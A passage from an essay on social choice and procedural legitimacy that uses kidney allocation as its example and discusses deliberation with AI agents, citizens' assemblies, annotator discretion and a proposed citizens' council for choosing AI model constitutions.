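Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". They also changed their own budgets after every process, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after watching an agent. Sending an agent may therefore reduce the reconsideration that supporters of deliberation value, although the difference here was small.

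**The study of influence.** In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, the researchers randomly varied the instructions that each person gave their agent. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the person wanted:

100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points).

If someone wanted to split the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the match is 80.

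People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating the numbers they preferred also helped. Exaggerated numbers were better than none but worse than honest ones. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did agents built on Claude Opus 5, while those built on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued by logic or by personal stories made no significant difference.

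Exaggerated reports brought less influence than honest ones, which is encouraging. But anyone who learns of the other results can gain by sending a long-winded, stubborn agent, and if everyone does so, the discussion gets worse for all of them. Software could limit message length and vary the speaking order, but it would be harder to stop people with a more persuasive model from gaining an advantage. The people in these discussions were simulated, though, and with nearly 6,000 discussions even small effects can be statistically significant.

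### Choosing the members of an assembly

Campaigners are also asking for human assemblies on AI policy. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that opinion polls indicate only broadly what the public would think of different regulations. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. It scheduled workshops for September 2026 to design a toolkit for running community assemblies on AI.

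A *mini-public* is a group of citizens chosen by lot to discuss an issue and make recommendations. Its organisers must decide which people it should resemble, and they usually set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and region. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) studied which characteristics made people in the UK feel represented. Respondents repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better, based on seven demographic and geographic attributes plus party, concern about climate change, or both.

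When 1,151 people judged profiles for a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered most. For a climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when the profiles left out party. In a second survey of 576 people, the profiles showed both, and party mattered most, followed by climate concern. Age and region generally came next. But people did not judge by politics alone. For the general assembly, party by itself predicted only 63% of choices, compared with 73% for a weighted combination of all eight attributes.

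Organisers might hope that demographic quotas will also produce a balance of opinions. To test this, Kalayci and colleagues used the 1,151 respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four sets of rules. They then calculated how many seats would have to change for a panel to match the pool's views on climate change:

| Method of selection | Average mismatch in views on climate | Seats out of 40 |
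|---|---|---|
| Random, without quotas | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographic, party and climate quotas | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Party affiliation and concern about climate change were moderately related in this pool, but party quotas hardly helped. An authority that wants a transplant assembly to reflect the public's views on waiting time would probably have to ask about those views when it recruits. Recruits would then have a new reason to misreport their views, because once supporters of life-years have filled their quota, another supporter can get a seat by claiming to favour the lottery.

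The survey measured whether one person felt represented by another, which is only one purpose of quotas. One respondent did not need members to share her ethnicity, gender or disability status, but still wanted the assembly to include people from those groups. Others cared about qualities that quotas can't easily cover. When the second survey asked what else would help, respondents most often suggested the ability to listen and take part constructively.

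### Deliberation and the four obstacles

**Impossibility theorems.** Deliberation may make cycles less likely, but they already seem to be rare in large electorates. It does little to settle which voting rule to use. The rankings of Ines, Tom and Ruth were single-peaked from the start, yet three rules gave three different results. Even if discussion made everyone's preferences perfectly single-peaked, the authority could still have to choose a rule. A new option that everyone prefers would remove the need for that choice, but participants cannot count on finding one.

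**Manipulation.** The median rule is strategyproof when preferences are fully single-peaked, but none of the Deliberative Polls reached that point. People can also manipulate the discussion itself. List describes a theorem about this. Suppose a discussion

- accepts any set of rankings and leaves everyone with a complete and transitive one;
- keeps a unanimous ranking unchanged;
- lets each person's initial ranking make a difference to their final one in at least some cases;
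- makes people's final view of any two options depend only on the group's initial views of those two.

With three or more options, the only discussion that meets these conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. The last condition protects against strategic talk by preventing people from changing others' views of two options by misrepresenting what they think of a third. List thinks it is probably too strict, since learning about a third option can be a good reason to rethink the first two. But without it, people may be able to mislead the group, and how often they do so depends on their motives.

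Deliberation helps most with unstable preferences. In the Deliberative Polls, the average share of factual questions that participants answered correctly rose by about 22 percentage points, so their later answers about their preferences rested on more knowledge than their first ones. That is a reason to favor the later answers, but the polls collected them at the end of the weekend, so they are not evidence that the new preferences will last. Discussion can also lead everyone to make the same mistake, for instance if the briefing materials overstate how long transplanted kidneys last.

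**Values that people cannot rank**

The Texas participants who moved from a tie to a single favourite may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have felt that they ought to have an answer after a weekend of discussion. Someone like Nadia could hear every argument about life-years and children and still find that neither patient has the stronger claim. Unlike a forced choice, discussion would at least let her say so and explain why.

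Deliberation also requires organisers to write the briefing, invite the experts, list the options and train the moderators, and each of these decisions can shift the result. List quotes the political theorist David van Mill's warning that very open discussion may leave the voting paradoxes in place, while discussion with enough rules to prevent them may restrict participants too much to be legitimate.

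Participants who still disagree at the end have to vote, and their choice may differ from the wider public's. On eight of the 13 issues in the Deliberative Polls, the majority winner changed after discussion. A designer who consulted such a panel would have to decide whether to follow the informed view of a few hundred people or the panel's initial view, which is probably closer to what the wider public still thinks.

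## Legitimacy from fair procedures

Suppose the transplant authority adopts the longest-wait policy, and Ines still thinks that life-years would have been better. Procedural theorists would tell her that she has reason to accept the decision because the authority made it openly, published its reasons, and lets her challenge them. On this view, the decision can be legitimate even if no voting rule would have picked longest wait from the public's rankings. Designers would then have to decide in a way that people who disagree have reason to accept, rather than discover what society as a whole prefers.

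### Fairness alone, or fairness and good results

Legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains. A person can think a policy unjust and still accept that the authority was entitled to adopt it.

John Locke and his followers held that such an entitlement comes from the consent of the governed. Their account suits some algorithms better than others. Someone who dislikes how a chatbot behaves can stop using it, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never agreed to the car's rules, and a kidney patient can't easily go elsewhere.

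Other philosophers replace actual consent with reasons everyone could accept. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. If shared reasons had to support each decision, few kidney policies would pass, because reasonable people disagree about them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers of Rawls require shared reasons only for the procedure. Ines and Ruth might both accept that a public body should decide after hearing from patients, even though they want different decisions.

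Pure proceduralists think a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2012), the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process behind it was politically and epistemically fair. Epistemic fairness concerns how a process treats people's knowledge, for instance whether a panel listens to dialysis patients as well as surgeons. Her account needs no separate standard for a good outcome, which helps when people disagree about what that standard should be.

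David Estlund thinks that fairness alone does not make a procedure legitimate. Tossing a coin between two laws treats everyone equally, but few people would want to govern a country that way. He also requires a democratic procedure to do better than chance at reaching right decisions, and people with different reasonable outlooks must be able to accept that it does. A wrong decision can still be legitimate if the procedure meets this standard. Instrumentalists go further and value democracy only for its outcomes, as *Extrinsic democratic proceduralism* explains.

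Peter's standard would require the authority to show that it ran a fair process, and Estlund's would also require evidence that the process tends to work. Ines would probably judge whether it works by years of life gained, and Ruth by whether long waits ended. They could agree that a process is bad if it keeps relying on wrong survival forecasts, so Estlund's requirement helps more with factual mistakes than with their dispute.

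### Four conditions for rationing health care

Health systems that cannot pay for every treatment have faced this problem for decades. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed a solution called *accountability for reasonableness*, which starts from the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles (Daniels, 2000).

According to Badano (2018), Daniels's own theory of justice, based on equality of opportunity, left many answers looking equally just on questions such as whether modest benefits to many people outweigh larger benefits to a few. Daniels therefore borrowed Rawls's idea of *pure procedural justice*, which applies where there is no independent test of the right result and an outcome is just because a fair process produced it.

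*Rationing for medicines by health care providers in Indonesia National Health Insurance* gives Daniels and Sabin's four conditions in full. The last column applies them to kidneys.

| Condition | Requirement | Kidney allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see decisions and the reasons for them | The authority publishes its policy, the software's weights and its reasons |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons bear on meeting health needs with limited resources | The authority may cite survival or years on dialysis, but not a hospital's wish to attract donors |
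| Appeals | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it | Ruth can show that the forecasts underrate older patients |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation secures the other three | An inspector checks that the software follows the published policy |

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes fair-minded people as those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. The relevance condition excludes bribes and favouritism, but it readily allows priorities based on either life-years or longest wait. The authority still has to choose between them, perhaps by a vote.

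*Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* objects that the relevance condition doesn't generally enable institutions to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. For example, many people in the kidney-exchange survey wanted the software to consider health-related behaviour such as drinking, but others would call that a punishment for past conduct. Both sides can be fair-minded, so an authority that counts only one of them as fair-minded has settled the question by definition.

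Publicity and appeals seem more useful here. If a real authority published simulations like those for the kidney exchange, patients with hard-to-match blood types could see how the priorities affected them and object. The authority would then have to answer their objections.

### Whether the losers accept the decision

Daniels and Sabin suggest that open and consistent procedures will make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. This prediction about behaviour is separate from the moral claim that people ought to accept such decisions. *Does accountability for reasonableness work* is a plan to use an audit tool to study the framework in England's clinical commissioning groups, which bought health care for local areas. An audit can measure how closely a group followed the framework's four conditions. Measuring acceptance also requires asking patients, especially those refused a drug,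 since patients who get the drug have little reason to question the process.

A survey experiment can separate the effect of the process from the effect of winning. Researchers would describe a decision to each participant, randomly varying whether the participant wins or loses and whether the process includes a hearing, a published reason and a right of appeal. Suppose 80% of winners accept the decision whatever the process, while acceptance among losers rises from 30% without these procedures to 40% with them. With equal numbers of winners and losers, overall acceptance rises from 55% to 60%. Reporting only the overall rate would obscure both the 10-point effect on losers and the much larger effect of winning.

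Trials of participatory AI only partly test whether fair procedures lead people to accept results they disagree with. Most participants in the moral graph study approved of the result, but they all went through the same process. Anthis and colleagues did vary the process, but the resulting budgets varied too. The clearest case of someone whose view lost is a single volunteer at the food charity, who disagreed with the staff's priorities but still called the algorithm fair.

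In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) credits new tools for public participation, along with changes in values and communication, with raising Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, citing the country's former digital minister, Audrey Tang. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and contained Covid-19 unusually well in 2020, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from participation.

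Even a large effect on acceptance would not establish legitimacy, because people may also accept a sham consultation that they mistake for a real one.

### Contracts with gaps

Even when everyone accepts a policy, cases will arise that its drafters did not foresee. In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the objective that designers give a machine to a contract. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and listing even the foreseeable cases is expensive.

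Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts still work because law and culture fill the gaps with implied terms. Suppose a hospital hires a coordinator to offer each kidney to whoever has been on the list longest. The man at the top of the list had a successful transplant abroad last month, but his clinic forgot to report it. The coordinator learns of this and passes him over. Her contract contains no such exception, but she knows what the list is for, and a court would read the exception into the contract if anyone sued. Software that follows only the written rule would offer him the kidney.

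Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can likewise connect incomplete instructions to the norms around them. This could work well for the man with the new kidney, because almost everyone would judge his case the same way. It is harder to decide whether time on dialysis before joining the list should count as waiting. If the community is divided on that question, there may be no implied term for the software to find, however well it predicts people's judgments.

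For those cases the authority would need something more like a court. The software would have to detect an unusual case and refer it to a panel with the power to decide. The panel would give reasons and keep a record, so the software could treat similar cases the same way later. If the same gap kept appearing, somebody would have to amend the written policy.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial part of preference data. Annotators must interpret the principles in those cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) therefore compares annotators with judges, and defines *alignment discretion* as the room they have to decide which response is better. For example, one annotator may favour a reply that calms an anxious patient,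 while another favours a reply that gives every risk, and each can cite a principle.

The paper develops measures of this discretion and applies them to two public collections of feedback to see which principles annotators implicitly put first. It concludes that current methods leave annotators too much discretion and that almost nobody scrutinises it. The result could be "alignment-washing", a false impression that a system complies with ethical principles. Annotators usually just pick a response, whereas judges usually have to explain their rulings, which a higher court can overturn.

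Reviewing the annotators' work would not be enough either. Razeghi notes that many judgments about how to apply a principle appear only in what a model writes after release. Auditors who evaluate a fixed set of texts can miss failures if the model's own replies differ. An appeals body for a language model would therefore need access to real replies as well as to the principles and test results.

### Fair principles for AI

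Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose the principles themselves. Besides adding up people's views, he considers two methods that don't require aggregation. One is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. He thinks human rights are the most promising candidate, since they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights against harm, which have the widest support, rule out some actions without setting priorities among the rest. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support, and neither kind of right would determine which of two patients should get a kidney they both need.

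Gabriel also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents. It found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what these words meant and how to apply them.

The other route is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Gabriel expects they would choose safety and perhaps human control, and that they might insist on benefits for the worst off. Designers can use this test without consulting anyone, so its result depends heavily on whether the designers correctly predict what people would choose.

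He also says a good process would give no party an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce principles that are concrete, comprehensive and stable. It would also cope with widespread moral error, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. These aims conflict to some extent, because concrete principles are harder to agree on than vague ones, and very stable ones are harder to correct.

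*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common goals for AI systems: following the user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling consider both too incomplete to guide systems that affect several parties. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a letter pressing a tenant to leave. Helping the landlord may harm the tenant, and "harmless" does not settle how much pressure is acceptable. They also object that neither goal takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They treat alignment as the fair treatment of those people's claims, and argue that the right principles are those that fair processes produce.

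*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that current methods fall well short of this. It contends that where reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI neither give adequate grounds for believing that a model's controversial outputs are right nor make those outputs politically legitimate.

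These arguments provide a standard for judging procedures, but they don't determine who should run them. Some philosophers doubt that such procedures should involve more of the public.

### The case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustices. He also thinks it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the calls. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

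This position is sensible for kidney allocation. If a public authority already answers to a legislature, publishing its weights and hearing appeals may achieve more than convening another panel. The position is less convincing for a private company's language model if no public body has a say over the principles in question. An institution that could act doesn't make participation redundant unless it does.

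Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to the sceptics more generally, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but that they consider misconceived. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means, which may explain part of the dispute. Himmelreich's own alternative would make AI governance more democratic.

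### Who controls a model's constitution

Developers currently write and amend the constitutions of their own models. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) points out that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution of Anthropic's Claude or the equivalent documents at other leading companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the public, but company staff decided which results to use. Publishing a constitution meets part of Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition, but an appeals process would require someone with the power to make the company reconsider.

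In June 2026 Frazier proposed a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 members would be randomly selected to represent the country and would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions without drafting any themselves. Candidates could come from AI companies, non-profits, universities, or members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures.

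Companies would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions to qualify for federal contracts. They could give up those contracts or offer other models elsewhere, but Frazier expects few to turn the contracts down, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the federal standard. The selection would stand for two years. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate the candidates and the resulting models. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the Council early and suggest amendments.

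The plan would give the public real power without requiring each Council member to write rules for a technology they have just begun to study. Its effect would depend on the candidates and the voting rule. If the Council selected the existing constitutions of three large companies, those companies could carry on as before. If a bare majority could fill all three places, 51 members could shut out the other 49, but under a proportional rule, a group with slightly more than a quarter of the votes could secure one place. Small minorities might also have no members on the Council. If its 100 seats were filled by a purely random draw, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about a 37% chance of getting none.

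CAISI would also have a lot of influence, even though it would not select the constitutions. Under Frazier's proposal, it would assess the candidates, recommend when to reconsider, and probably play a central role in preparing the briefing. Industry experts would help compile the training materials. Members who depend on one source of information could be easy to steer even if they vote freely.

Rose, who used to work at Meta, supports the idea and cites Meta's Oversight Board as a proof of concept. The expert-led Board rules on disputes over content on Meta's platforms, so it is closer to a court than to Frazier's Council, which would choose rules in advance. According to the incomplete-contracting argument, a model's constitution needs both kinds of body, because the Council's choices would leave gaps that someone would have to fill between selections.

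### Choosing the first procedure

Whoever sets up the Council has to decide its size, its powers and who is eligible before any member can vote. Baum reports that the researcher Mahendra Prasad calls this the *democratic imposition problem*. A social choice process needs procedural legitimacy, but someone has to impose some values to design it.

A vote on the procedure may not help. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the Borda count chose the lottery, instant runoff chose life-years, and ranked pairs chose longest wait. Suppose those voters first have to choose one of the three rules, they know what each would produce, and they care only about the resulting policy. Each voter will then rank the rules in the same order as the policies they produce, so a voter who ranks the lottery first will rank the Borda count first. If they use the Borda count to choose a rule, the Borda count will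 win, and the same is true of instant runoff and ranked pairs.

People can partly avoid this by choosing the rule before anyone knows the rankings, much as Rawls's parties choose principles without knowing their own positions in society. They can also start with an imperfect procedure and use it to choose a better one. That works only if the people who hold power under the first procedure don't use it to block changes. For example, if surgeons hold all the seats at first, they will decide whether patients get any.

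Procedural theories give reasons to prefer some uses of the designers' influence over others, though they do not eliminate it. A voting rule is easier to challenge when the authority announces it, defends it and can later reverse it than when a developer chooses it unknowingly by picking a method for fitting rewards.

### Votes, capture and delay

Fair procedures can also involve voting, which brings back the problem of aggregation. Three members of an appeals panel may split over life-years as the judges did in the contract case. The majority's view of the policy then doesn't follow from its views of the reasons. Daniels and Sabin's requirement to publish relevant reasons makes this conflict visible but doesn't include a rule for resolving it.

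Openness makes some manipulation harder, because an authority that has to explain why it dropped an option can less easily drop one to benefit a friend. But an interest group that can influence the appointment of a few panel members may no longer need to influence thousands of survey answers. Appeals can also favour people with the time, money and confidence to bring them.

Fair procedures also take time. A donated kidney stays usable for only a day or two, so a patient who wins an appeal a month later may change the policy but will not get that kidney. A self-driving car's decision in a crash can be reviewed only afterwards. Systems that act this fast need rules that people have examined in advance, while a chatbot can sometimes decline a request and refer it to a person. The two-year term in Frazier's proposal is a compromise between stability and speed, and CAISI can call an early review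 as a safeguard.

### Fair processes with unjust results

A panel could meet all four conditions and still adopt a policy that leaves older patients with almost no chance of a transplant. It might have published its reasons and rejected the patients' appeals after an honest discussion. A pure proceduralist could call the decision legitimate while criticising its content, but that distinction offers little to a patient who may die as a result.

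Designers can limit what a procedure may decide, as Germany did when it prohibited driverless cars from weighing lives by personal features. Gabriel (2022) argues that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote substantively fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. Setting such limits seems better than relying on procedure alone, but it brings back some of the disagreement the procedure was supposed to handle, because people will dispute which limits are justified. For example, older patients might want a guaranteed minimum share of kidneys, which younger patients might consider unfair.

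A right of appeal can correct some injustices later, but only for people who can use it. Someone who will need a transplant in twenty years cannot challenge today's policy, and a person abroad who is affected by an American model would have no seat on Frazier's Council.

### The three approaches compared

Fair procedures, aggregation and deliberation are listed separately in the table but overlap in practice, since a fair procedure may include a discussion and will usually involve a vote.

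| Obstacle | Aggregation | Deliberation before a vote | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility theorems | Designers must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and the choice of rule can decide the result | Cycles may become rarer, but the group still needs a rule | The result need not express a collective preference, but panels still vote and someone must choose the first procedure |
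| Manipulation | Strategyproof rules have serious costs and don't prevent loaded questions | Participants can question each other, but organisers and dominant speakers can steer them | Published reasons and appeals expose some abuses, but a few appointments may be enough for capture |
| Unstable preferences | Random errors can cancel in large samples, but shared ones do not | People answer with more knowledge, though their new views may not last | A decision stands until someone revises it for stated reasons, so it may outlast public support |
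| Values people cannot rank | Designers must fill in missing rankings, use ranges or leave cases open | People can explain why they are torn, but may remain so | A panel can decide without claiming that one option is better, but needs some other ground, such as a lottery |

A fair procedure differs most from the alternatives in the last row. A panel deciding between Nadia's two patients can give the kidney to B, or draw lots, and publish that it found neither patient's claim stronger. The patient who loses can then dispute how the panel decided, and nobody has to pretend that the public ranked the two patients.
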